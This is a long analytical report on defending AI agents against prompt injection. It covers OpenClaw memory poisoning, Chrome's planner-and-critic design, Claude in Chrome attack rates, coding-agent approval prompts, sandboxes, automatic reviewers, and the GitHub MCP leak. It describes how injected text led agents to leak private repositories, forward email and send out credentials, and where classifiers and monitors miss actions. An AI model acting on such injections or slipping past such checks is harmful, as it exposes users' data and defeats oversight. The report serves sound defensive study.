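In *ZoneClaw* (October 2026), Ma, Lin and colleagues tested an adaptation of Cheng and Tsao's design on OpenClaw, with much worse results. They studied attacks on the agent's long-term memory, which OpenClaw keeps as notes in files that it loads at the start of every session. While doing a legitimate task, the agent may save a plausible update from a stranger's message, such as a new address for some documentation. In a later session, it may follow that note as if it came from the user.

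The team ran each of four such attacks 30 times per model.

| What the false note changed | Claude Sonnet 4.6, undefended | Claude Sonnet 4.6, split | GPT-5.5, undefended | GPT-5.5, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who received a hidden copy of an email | 21 | 1 | 29 | 11 |
| Which chat channels received an update | 28 | 22 | 29 | 26 |
| Which website the agent trusted for documentation | 30 | 21 | 22 | 5 |
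| Where the agent recommended buying a product | 18 | 16 | 4 | 6 |
| Successful attacks out of 120 | 97 | 60 | 84 | 48 |

The split stopped most of the hidden email copies but did little about the extra chat channel. Ma and colleagues point out that an outside email address looks odd by itself, while the chat channel looked like a normal internal one. They explain that a rule in a stranger's message can reach the actor intact even after the reader converts it to the structured format. The content that crossed the boundary in Cheng and Tsao's experiment did no harm, but here the agent's job included learning from what it read, and similar content often changed its later actions.

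Ma and colleagues adapted the design themselves, compared it with their own competing defence, and used a kind of attack that Cheng and Tsao hadn't tested, so this isn't a replication. But they do supply some of the missing measurements. On 30 office tasks without attacks, using GPT-5.5, the split lowered the average score from 50.6% to 39.2%. In the hidden-copy scenario, using Qwen3.7-Plus, it roughly doubled the cost of a run and increased its duration from 78 to 134 seconds. It barely reduced the number of successful attacks, from 14 of 15 to 13 of 15.

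Ma and colleagues' own system lets the agent save strangers' claims, but only in a separate file that the acting agent doesn't read. Another agent moves a claim into trusted memory only if the user's policy or existing trusted notes support it. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the false claims stayed in the separate file in 119 of 120 runs, and none of the attacks succeeded. Two further attacks, designed with knowledge of the system, also failed in all 30 runs. The system depends on the judgement of the approving agent, which is itself a model, but checking whether a claim has support is a more specific task than deciding whether a message looks hostile.

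### Setting up a reader in OpenClaw

OpenClaw's documentation recommends a similar split, in which a reader agent with no tools, or only read-only tools, summarises untrusted content and passes the summary to the main agent. The owner has to set this up. OpenClaw's Gmail connection gives each incoming message its own conversation, but it doesn't take any tools away from the agent that reads it. By default, any agent can also message any other. If an owner adds a reader but keeps that default, the reader may be able to message the main agent directly, bypassing the structured summary.

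## Google's design for the agent in Chrome

A reader agent can reduce an email to a few fields. A web page is harder to reduce because the agent has to find the right buttons and forms, which differ from site to site. In Google's browser agent, the model that plans the task therefore reads the pages itself. A second model, which receives no page content, can block the planner's proposed actions.

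Google launched auto browse, an agent in its Chrome browser, on 28 January 2026. Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026) lists shopping and comparing hotel prices as uses. Auto browse can open any site that the user is signed in to, so an attacker who took it over might reach the user's email or shopping accounts. The logged-out mode in OpenAI's Atlas was meant to prevent this.

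### The planner and the critic

The planner is a Gemini model that receives the user's request and the content of the current page, and proposes the next action. Parker (2025), writing for Chrome's security team in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, says that reading page content makes the planner "inherently vulnerable" to indirect prompt injection. Google trains the model on known attacks and uses spotlighting, which directs it to prefer the user's instructions over those on the page. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks nearly always beat a published version of spotlighting. A classifier also checks every page for injections while the planner works and can block the actions that follow, though Parker concedes that it can't catch everything.

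The second model is the User Alignment Critic. Before Chrome carries out an action, the critic compares it with the user's goal and approves or vetoes it. The critic receives only metadata about the action, so instructions an attacker puts on the page don't reach it. Parker names Willison's two-model design and CaMeL as partial inspirations.

Parker doesn't list what the metadata contains. If it gives only the position of a click, the critic may not be able to tell what the click will do. If the planner describes its own action to the critic, a hijacked planner could describe it falsely. If Chrome takes the description from the page, the description may include text the website wrote, such as a button's label. Parker claims only that web content can't poison the critic "directly".

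After vetoing an action, the critic sends feedback so that the planner can try another, and after repeated failures the planner can hand the task back to the user. The feedback is useful when the planner has made an ordinary mistake, but it could also help a hijacked planner find an action that passes. The number of retries therefore matters, and Google hasn't published it.

### Limits on websites

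Browsers normally keep websites apart, so a page from one site can't read the user's email on another. An agent that works across sites can carry data between them. To limit this, Google's design keeps two lists of origins for each task. An origin is roughly a single website. The agent may read from origins on the first list, and may read, click and type on origins on the second.

A gating function decides whether a site the planner proposes is relevant to the task. Like the critic, it receives no page content. Chrome then hides content that comes from unlisted origins from the model. This includes content in frames, which are parts of a page that load from another site and often contain advertisements. A separate fixed rule restricts the web addresses the model writes to known public ones, because an address can carry private data out, as in EchoLeak.

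The design gates the agent's capabilities by website. If the user's bank isn't on either list, a hijacked planner can't read the bank's site. But a website often contains text by many people. A shop's reviews come from the shop's own origin, and so does anything an advertiser's script writes into the main page.

In *What It Is, Not What It Says*, Iqbal (2026) measured the second problem on 1,270 real pages. Of the elements that third parties had created or changed, the browser's standard method attributed 58.7% to the site itself. A check that hides unrelated frames would let these elements through. Conflux has a similar gap when its records of authorship are wrong.

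Iqbal's own system, INTACT, records which script wrote each element and shows the model one element at a time, so the text of an advertisement can't influence a decision about the payment button. It asks the user before acting on anything from a third party. On 1,091 pages with planted attacks, 12.8% of the attacks got past INTACT's planner, compared with 73.1% for a conventional planner. The attacks that got past INTACT's planner could at most produce a request for the user's consent. The isolation disrupted 3.7% of tasks. The conventional planner was a test baseline, not Chrome's agent, so these figures don't measure Google's defences. INTACT trusts what a site's own server delivers, which seems to include customer reviews.

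### Confirmations

Chrome asks the user before the agent opens sensitive sites on a fixed list, such as banking and medical sites. It also asks before using a saved password to sign in, and the model never receives the password.

Purchases, messages and similar steps are harder to recognise, because any site can have them. Parker writes that the agent "will try to" pause before them. According to Google's help page *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Gemini may ask the user to take over to finalise a payment, accept terms of service or create an account. It aims to ask for confirmation before it sends a message, submits a form, changes the user's data or schedules an event. The page also warns that Gemini might complete a purchase without permission, and that the user is responsible if it does.

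Google makes a firmer promise to its business customers. In *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) writes that Chrome requires explicit human approval before any high-stakes action. The help page is probably more accurate, because Chrome can ask for approval only if it recognises an action as high-stakes. Even then, users who see many prompts may approve them without reading them.

### One purchase

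Suppose a user asks for a black T-shirt in medium for under $25. In the full design, the purchase goes as follows.

| Step | What the planner does | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | It drafts a plan. | The user reviews the plan before starting the task. |
| Open the shop | It proposes the shop's website. | The gating function decides whether the site is relevant. |
| Read the product page | It receives the page without frames from unlisted origins. | The classifier checks the page for injections and can block what follows. |
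| Fill the basket | It proposes a click that adds the T-shirt. | The critic compares the action with the request. |
| Sign in | It asks to use the saved login. | The user gives or refuses permission. |
| Pay | It pauses at the payment page. | The user completes the purchase or abandons it. |

Suppose a review on the product page contains an injection. If it sends the planner to the user's webmail, the gating function should block the visit, because email has nothing to do with the request. If it makes the planner add a $200 gift card to the basket, the critic should veto the action. But if it makes the planner choose a worse T-shirt for $24, every action fits the request, and only the user could notice the problem, at the payment page. Progent can't stop such attacks either.

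### An exposed planner and a shielded critic

An injection can't add a tool call in Willison's design, but in Chrome it can make the planner propose any action, so the user depends on another safeguard to block it. For many actions that safeguard is the critic, which is itself a model and can misjudge. A vague request also gives the critic less to check an action against, since almost any travel purchase could fit "sort out my trip to Lisbon".

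Google's design lets the agent react to the page. If the medium size is sold out, or a pop-up covers the basket, the planner can reread the page and choose another step. Foerster and colleagues' agents, which couldn't do this, lost much of their performance.

The critic also has an easier task than the classifier that failed in Copilot. It only has to detect that a gift card doesn't match the user's request for a T-shirt, which doesn't require recognising hostile wording.

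### Tests, rewards and known flaws

Google hasn't published how often attacks on auto browse succeed. Parker describes automated systems that generate hostile websites, starting from attacks written by security researchers, and says engineers judge each change by how often the attacks succeed. He doesn't say how often the critic vetoes harmless actions. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much protection the critic adds beyond the planner's training.

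Google offers outsiders up to $20,000 for a demonstrated breach of the agent's security boundaries, and Berschadski repeated the offer in August 2026. In the meantime, Google had cut its standard payments for Chrome bugs in response to a surge of reports produced with AI, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties*. A complete takeover of Chrome still earns up to $250,000, so the reward for breaching the agent is fairly modest by comparison.

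The best-documented flaw let a malicious browser extension use the privileges of Chrome's Gemini panel to reach the camera, microphone and local files (OECD, *Google Chrome Gemini AI Vulnerability Exposes Users to Surveillance and Data Theft*, 2026). Unit 42, a research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the flaw, and Google patched it in January 2026. The extension took over a privileged part of the browser, so the attacker didn't have to fool the critic. The telematics unit in the 2010 car experiments offered a similar way around the defenses.

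In its July release notes, Google (2026) also listed a high-severity flaw in how a component called Actor checked untrusted input. Actor's name suggests a connection with the agent, but the one-line entry doesn't describe what an attacker could have done.

### Claude for Chrome

Anthropic's browser agent, Claude in Chrome, began as a pilot called Claude for Chrome in August 2025. It also combines a model that reads pages with a separate check on proposed actions, but this check receives the latest screenshot, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*. The check may therefore be better than Google's critic at predicting what a click will do, but text on the page can reach it too.

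Unlike Google, Anthropic publishes how often prompt injections succeed. The first row below comes from eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*, the second from Anthropic, and the others from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*.

| Test | Model | Successful attacks without added safeguards | With the safeguards of the time stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Pilot version | 23.6% | 11.2% |
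| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% (November 2025) |
| August 2026 | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% (November 2025) |
| August 2026 | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% (August 2026) |

The two rows for Opus 4.5 show how much these rates depend on the attacks used. With safeguards from November 2025, the model let through 1.4% of attacks in that month's test and 16.7% in the later one, which used stronger attacks from professional testers. The tests may differ in other ways too, but a low rate doesn't carry over to attacks that nobody has tried yet. The same caution applies to the 0% for Opus 5. Another model, Fable 5, let through 0.3% with the same safeguards, all in cases that Anthropic considers low-severity.

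Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.6 was working through a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Newer models do much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded after 15 attempts.

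These tests don't cover a flaw that Manifold Security published in July 2026. Another extension in the same browser could make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents or calendar by starting one of nine tasks built into Claude for Chrome. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Claude's extension waited for a click but never checked that the user had made it.

Anthropic had responded to an earlier flaw in May by limiting outside callers to a fixed set of tasks. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* points out that this restricted which tasks a caller could request but not who could call. The Hacker News (2026) reports that in Claude's default mode the user still had to approve the forged task. In "Act without asking" mode the task ran without a prompt, and Manifold raised its severity rating from high to critical. Anthropic had released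 no patch by 14 July.

In September, the researcher Gal Weizman showed that a single malicious extension could hijack AI assistants in five products, including Chrome and Claude. Trent (2026) writes in *Security Check-in Quick Hits* that the extension gave the assistant a complete set of instructions. Google and Microsoft have issued patches. The Chrome flaw may be the one Google fixed in January, since its catalogue number dates from early in the year. A critic would do little to stop this method in any agent, because the request it checked the actions against would also come from the attacker.

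### What has changed since launch

Gemini Spark, another Google agent, can now use auto browse in the user's own browser, together with information from connected apps and past chats. Spark asks for confirmation before each task that involves browsing. Google is also developing WebMCP, which lets websites offer tools to agents. Google warns in its Chrome guidance that attackers can manipulate agents through these tools (Montti, 2026, *WebMCP Can Be Used To Hijack AI Agents, Chrome Warns*).

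Google has tightened oversight somewhat. Chrome's history now marks the pages the agent visited in the background, and the help page lists more steps that need the user than Parker did, including web forms and new accounts. In companies, an agent can't reach data that the employee isn't allowed to see. That limits the damage, but a stranger's text could still lead the agent to misuse the permissions the employee does have.

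It is unclear whether the limits on websites have changed. Chrome's first version tracked only the list of sites where the agent could act, and Parker said Google would tune the system after seeing how people used it. Bawa (2026), in *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security*, confirmed in April that this tuning was under way. In August, Berschadski still described the limits but did not say whether Chrome now keeps a separate list of sites the agent can read.

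Anthropic has loosened its restrictions more visibly. The pilot blocked financial sites, but Claude now asks for permission to open them. In the newer side panel, Claude by default carries out actions without asking the user if the automatic check rates them low-risk. Anthropic justifies this with its injection results and the new check on each action. However, it doesn't say in its announcement whether that check would stop a task started by another extension. In July, the obstacle to such a task was the approval box.

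## Approval prompts and added connectors in coding agents

Google's agent in Chrome asks for confirmation at a few steps, such as a payment. A coding agent, which edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, can take hundreds of steps in a session, and many of them could do damage. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could originally read files freely but needed approval to change a file, run a command or use the network, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Anthropic expected its users, mostly developers, to understand a command before allowing it.

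Within weeks, Anthropic noticed that people paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them, an effect it calls approval fatigue. Users and Anthropic have since removed many of the prompts, and OpenAI's competing agent, Codex, has changed similarly.

### Standing rules, skipped prompts and automatic approval

Users can weaken the boundary. In Claude Code, they can click "don't ask again", write a rule that always allows a type of command, or turn off every prompt with the "dangerously skip permissions" setting. In *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026), Anthropic announced a replacement for that setting and acknowledged that some developers were using the original. Some car owners similarly bypass the gateway.

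Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by the summer, a quarter of interactive sessions started with approval prompts turned off. In June, 49.5% of people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule allowing some shell commands, typed commands that can operate the whole computer, to run without a prompt.

Many of these rules allow far more than they seem to. A rule that allows any Python program allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files or send them to a server. The rule checks how a command starts but not what it does, just as the Leaf's gateway let diagnostic messages through by number. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had a rule allowing any Python program. One user had permanently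 allowed Codex to start another copy of itself without any restrictions.

The companies also loosened the boundary. OpenAI launched Codex as a cloud service in May 2025 and let users turn on internet access less than three weeks later. Access was off by default, and OpenAI's documentation warned of prompt injection and stolen code, as Willison (2025) noted in *Codex agent internet access*. In 2026 both companies introduced modes in which a model approves actions for the user.

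| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 3 June 2025 | OpenAI lets users give Codex internet access while it works. |
| October 2025 | Anthropic adds an optional sandbox to Claude Code. |
| 24 March 2026 | Anthropic previews auto mode, in which a model reviews Claude Code's actions. |
| April 2026 | OpenAI releases Auto-review, a similar mode for Codex. |
| 10 July 2026 | Anthropic makes auto mode available to all Claude Code users. |
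| 14 August 2026 | Auto mode becomes the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. |
| 22 October 2026 | Anthropic announces that auto mode will become the default in most other Claude apps the following week. |

Codex has changed less. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it still sends approval requests to the user by default, and Auto-review is optional.

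### How carefully people check prompts

Claude Code's users approved about 93% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%. Most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so these rates don't prove that people had stopped paying attention. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, but a developer may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another approach.

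In a controlled study, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise. At some point in each session, the company replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

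Fatigue could explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but not why about five in six testers approved the command early on. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have assumed nothing could go wrong because they were working on someone else's code in a test environment. Developers would probably be more careful with their own projects, so the study may underestimate how careful they are. Anthropic also published the study to justify a change to its own product.

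Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring both checks would have blocked 943.

Earlier data from Anthropic partly support a more favourable view of users. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let Claude run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when necessary.

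Interrupting the agent is a reasonable way to supervise it when it writes bad code. It is less useful against theft, because the data may be gone by the time the user interrupts. Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections, and next most often because it was slow or doing too much. None of the five reasons Anthropic lists is a suspected attack.

Even an attentive user can't use an approval prompt to stop actions that happen before it appears. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, researchers reported that Claude Code read a project's settings, which could include commands to run, before it asked the user whether to trust the project. Anthropic now delays this step until the user agrees.

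### Sandboxes and the paths they leave open

A sandbox limits what commands can do, so the user doesn't have to judge each one. In Claude Code's sandbox, commands can read files, but they can change only those in the project folder and connect only to approved servers. The operating system enforces these limits on any program a command starts.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why both limits are necessary. A hijacked agent with open network access could send the user's secret keys to an attacker. If the agent could change any file, it could escape the sandbox and reach the network, much as the Jeep's main processor removed its restrictions by rewriting the interface chip. To guard against this, Codex can't change the subfolder that holds its own settings, even inside the project folder.

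The sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. Because this stricter technical limit left users with fewer actions to approve, they could give the remaining ones more attention. The figure measures convenience and doesn't show how many attacks the sandbox would stop.

A sandbox still has to allow some network connections. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one. The virtual machine could connect only to approved addresses, which had to include Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed that a hostile file could make Claude upload the user's documents to an attacker's account on that service. The network filter checked the destination but not the account, just as the browser in EchoLeak approved a Microsoft service that could pass data on. Anthropic's new filter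 accepts only requests that carry the session's credentials.

In a February 2026 test, an Anthropic researcher emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like a routine task but included an instruction to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, there was nothing suspicious for the model's training or a classifier to detect. A sandbox that blocked the connection or access to the credentials file would have kept the credentials from being sent.

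### Automatic reviewers

Auto mode in Claude Code allows reading and most edits in the project folder without review. A language-model classifier checks riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the web pages and files the agent has read. This shields it from much of an attacker's text, as with Chrome's critic. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations either, so a hijacked agent can't use them to get an action approved.

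The shielding makes some actions harder to judge. If the agent tries to cancel a job by number, the classifier can't determine whether the number came from a search or the agent made it up. In most of the mistakes Anthropic examined, however, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to clean up some code as permission to overwrite the project's history.

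Codex's Auto-review checks only actions that need approval, such as leaving the sandbox or using the network. Trębacz and colleagues give an example from OpenAI's internal use in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer method for four of those seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

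| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions missed when the agent exceeded its instructions | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of artificial cases |
| Data theft or injection attempts missed | 5.7% of 1,000 artificial theft attempts | 0.7% of artificial injection cases |
| What happens after repeated refusals | The user takes over approvals after three in a row or 20 in total | The session stops |

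The companies used different tests, so the figures don't show which reviewer is better. Both admit their reviewers make mistakes. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands. Anthropic writes that auto mode improves on skipping every prompt, but is arguably a step backwards for someone who checks each action carefully.

After Anthropic improved the classifier, an outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested Claude Code and Codex on 72 prompt injection scenarios, running each ten times. No attack succeeded against Claude's newest models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But even with every safeguard in Claude Code turned off, only 0.09% of attacks on the Claude models succeeded on average. The models' own resistance therefore explains nearly all of the result, and the test provides little evidence about the classifier.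 The attacks had also been developed against an older Claude model, not against auto mode.

Willison (2026), in a commentary also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he would like more independent evidence, and notes that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands in the tester study. He doubts that any such check could catch a malicious software package that the agent seems to have an ordinary reason to run. He would prefer agents that can't reach anything harmful.

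### How connectors combine

Many coding agents can also use outside services. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* describes the Model Context Protocol (MCP) as a standard for connecting AI models to tools such as databases, websites and files. A connector, or MCP server, gives the agent a set of tools for one service, and users can add connectors one at a time.

Suppose a developer adds a connector that reads the company's internal design documents, which only employees write. It gives the agent private data, but no text from strangers and no way to send anything out. Later the developer adds a connector for a public bug tracker, where anyone can report a fault and the agent can reply. If the agent has no other tools, each connector is fairly harmless alone, but together they give it all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

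| Connector | Private data | Text from strangers | A way to send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal documents, read only | Yes | No | No |
| Public bug tracker, read and reply | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both in one session | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A hostile bug report could make the agent copy a design document into a public reply. Checking each new connector on its own would miss this danger, because it comes from the combination of connectors.

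Sandboxes may not help either. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, and connectors run outside it, directly on the user's computer, according to Anthropic's documentation. Codex asks for approval when a connector labels an action as having side effects, and always asks when the action is labelled "destructive". This works only if the connector's developer has labelled the action correctly. A connector that runs on someone else's server can also change after the user has approved it.

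### The GitHub connector

A single connector can be enough to expose private data. GitHub is a website where developers store code in repositories, which can be public or private. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (May 2025) showed that an agent using GitHub's official connector could leak a user's private repositories. Willison called this another case of the lethal trifecta.

The connector worked through the user's own account, so the agent could read everything the user could, including private repositories. Anyone could send text to the agent by filing an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. The agent could also publish text by proposing a change to that repository.

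In the demonstration, the user asked Claude to look at the open issues in a public repository. One issue contained an injection. Claude read the user's private repositories and published some of their contents, including the user's salary and plans to move abroad, in a proposed change that anyone could read.

By default, the Claude Desktop app asked the user to confirm each tool call. Invariant Labs notes that many people choose "Always Allow" instead and stop monitoring individual actions. As with Hardy's compiler, the problem was that a program used its owner's authority for someone else. The connector's code contained no error that GitHub could fix.

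Invariant Labs suggested limiting the agent to one repository per session, a rule the company's product can enforce. Under this rule, an agent that had read an issue in the public repository could not then open a private one. This would have stopped the demonstrated attack, but it would also rule out any task that needs two repositories.

In December 2025, GitHub (2025) added an optional lockdown mode that hides issues and comments in public repositories unless their author has permission to change the code there. This also hides bug reports from ordinary users, which are often the reason for asking an agent to read the issues. GitHub also began removing invisible characters and other hidden text by default, but this can't stop an injection written in visible words. Another new option lets developers load only the tools they need, such as two instead of 27. GitHub presents this mainly as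 a way to save space in the model's input, but it also brings the agent closer to least privilege.

GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026) describes a flaw later found in the lockdown mode. When several people shared one copy of the connector, the connector used the first user's credentials for everyone's lockdown checks.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a way to check such combinations in advance. It limits an unsupervised agent to two of three properties: (A) handling untrusted input, (B) accessing sensitive systems or private data, and (C) changing something or communicating outward. The rule is meant to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections.

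Meta applies the rule to an email assistant. To remove A, the assistant could read messages only from trusted senders. To remove B, it could work without access to real private data. To restrict C, it could send messages only to trusted recipients, or send them only after a person has checked the draft.

An agent can also change its combination of properties during a session. For example, it could browse the web without access to private data, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it accesses internal systems. If a task needs all three properties at once, the agent must have a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

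The agent in the GitHub demonstration had all three. Under Claude Desktop's default settings, the user confirmed each tool call, so the arrangement appears to have complied with the rule. It stopped complying once the user chose "Always Allow", although the agent's tools and access had not changed.

Even with the prompts on, compliance may have provided little protection. Meta says following the rule reduces the severity of the risks "deterministically". This is true when software removes one of the three properties, because a hijacked agent can't use an ability it doesn't have. When the agent keeps all three and a person approves its actions, safety depends on how often that person notices something wrong. In Anthropic's study, people missed more than 86% of the dangerous commands. Meta acknowledges that a design can follow the rule and still fail because a user confirms a warning without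 reading it.

The study doesn't show that all human approval is this weak. The user in Meta's email example would check a message and its recipient, which is much easier than working out what a shell command does. If the assistant asked only about new recipients, the user would also see few prompts. But few prompts may not be enough, because the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

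Meta's example coding agent doesn't depend on a person approving each action. The agent can change internal systems, so it has B and C, and Meta removes A by filtering data by author. People only review data that the filter may have blocked by mistake. GitHub's lockdown mode applies a similar filter to public repositories. For tasks where human approval is impractical, Meta is researching agents that supervise other agents. Auto mode and Auto-review already do this, but they miss some harmful actions, so a developer would have to decide whether they count as reliable.

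### Lockdown Mode in ChatGPT

OpenAI has also introduced a setting that removes abilities instead of checking how the agent uses them. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced Lockdown Mode on 13 February for organisations, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June. It mainly restricts the ways data could leave. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* lists what changes:

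| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | ChatGPT can use only stored copies of pages. |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web. Users can still upload and generate images. |
| Deep research and agent mode | Off |
| Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editor | Users can't give it network access. |
| File downloads for data analysis | Off, although ChatGPT can still use files that the user uploads. |
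| Connected apps on personal accounts | Live access and actions that change something are blocked if they conflict with the protections. |
| Connected apps in managed workspaces | Administrators choose which apps and actions remain available. |

When ChatGPT reads stored pages, it doesn't have to contact a website that could be collecting data for an attacker. The image restriction blocks the kind of route EchoLeak used. An injection in a stored page or an uploaded file can still reach the model and make its answer wrong. Data can still leave through an app that an administrator has allowed.

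Willison likes that fixed rules enforce these limits, because an attacker can't get around them by persuasion, as might happen with a model. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings don't provide robust protection against a determined attempt to steal data. OpenAI says most users don't need Lockdown Mode, and people with personal accounts can turn it off for a single chat when they need a feature it disables.

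Codex's sandbox blocks network access by default. Developers can allow it in the settings, where OpenAI labels network access "Elevated Risk". Lockdown Mode doesn't change network access in Codex.

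## What the cases share and where the comparison fails

Each of the nine cases, three from cars and six from AI agents, has an exposed part, some privileged actions and a barrier between them.

| Case | Exposed part | Privileged actions | What stood between | Permitted path used | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test car and Jeep Cherokee | Telematics unit, head unit | Braking, steering | Split buses and, in the Jeep, an interface chip | Firmware updates that reached the barrier through an exposed part | Sprint blocked connections, a recall closed the open services, and later models got a gateway |
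| Tesla and Nissan Leaf | Browser, Bluetooth | Braking, steering, door locks | A dedicated gateway | Gateway updates (Tesla), diagnostic messages (Leaf) | Tesla added signature checks and repaired them; Nissan disclosed no measures |
| Fiat Chrysler's repair gateway | Diagnostic socket | Calibrating and reprogramming parts | A secure gateway | Registered tools; some owners fit a bypass instead | New EU rules match the checks to the possible harm |
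| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Incoming email | Sending private data out | Classifier, link filter, list of approved sites | Image requests through approved services | Microsoft closed the reported routes |
| Two-model designs | Reader model | The planner's tool calls | A controller program | Values that the reader returns | CaMeL added data labels; Twin Agent allowed short hints |
| Progent and FIDES | Text in the agent's context | Tool calls | Rules outside the model | Calls that the policy allows | Conflux added the permissions of everyone who influenced a call |
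| Split OpenClaw agent | Reader agent | Sending email | Separate tool lists, a structured summary | Sentences in the summary | ZoneClaw put strangers' claims in a separate file |
| Google's agent in Chrome | A planner that reads web pages | Purchases, messages, forms | Critic, site limits, confirmations | No published attack, but actions that fit the request would pass | More steps need the user |
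| Coding agents | Files, web pages, bug reports | Running commands, publishing data | Approval prompts, sandboxes | Standing permissions, approved connectors | Automatic reviewers, optional lockdown modes |

The evidence is uneven. Researchers attacked working products in the Jeep, Tesla, Leaf, Copilot and coding-agent cases, but tested the two-model designs, Progent, FIDES and the split OpenClaw agent mostly on simulated tasks. The repair gateway case is mainly a dispute about access. Google hasn't published how often attacks on its Chrome agent succeed.

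### Rewriting the barrier

The car attacks strongly support the rule that the exposed side must not be able to rewrite the barrier. The Jeep's interface chip and the Tesla's gateway both accepted firmware from the computers they restricted, and researchers exploited this in both cars. The Leaf's interface chip blocked this attack by checking firmware signatures, so researchers had to find a memory error instead.

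An agent's barrier can also depend on a policy, a settings file or stored notes, which an attacker can change without replacing any program. Claude Code, for example, read project settings early, which let a stranger's files configure the tool meant to contain them. To guard against such changes, Progent requires approval for any policy update that would let the agent do more.

Protecting a control from alteration isn't enough, however. The Leaf's gateway and the browser's list of approved sites in EchoLeak both failed without anyone altering them. In Willison's two-model design, the model that reads untrusted input can't change the controller, but an attacker can still supply a false address for Bob.

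### Maintenance exceptions

Maintenance functions helped researchers in every car they broke into. The first test car's CD player had a forgotten update function. Diagnostic messages silenced the Jeep's parking assistant. A diagnostic function in the Tesla's gateway bypassed its list of permitted commands, and the Leaf's gateway let through the whole range of diagnostic messages. These functions have to be powerful, but drivers don't need them on the road, so a carmaker could restrict them heavily with little effect on most owners.

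Repairers need them, so the strictest rule can't simply be a ban or a permission that only the carmaker grants. The EU's new rules, which require more proof where the possible harm is greater, are a reasonable attempt at compromise.

Agents have no close equivalent of a workshop tool, and most of the agent cases don't cover maintenance. The nearest equivalent is an exception that users make for convenience, such as a standing rule in Claude Code that allows any Python program. It fails as the Leaf's diagnostic range did, because it permits a whole category whose members range from harmless to destructive. For agents, a more useful version of the lesson is to be strict about any exception that covers a category of commands rather than a particular effect.

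### Where different teams' parts meet

The 2011 car study found almost all of its flaws at the boundaries between code from different organisations. The Jeep case involved three companies, none of which blocked the connection. In Copilot, the link filter and the chat window used different definitions of a link. Connectors in coding agents are an extreme example of this boundary problem, because two connectors that are harmless separately can be dangerous when combined.

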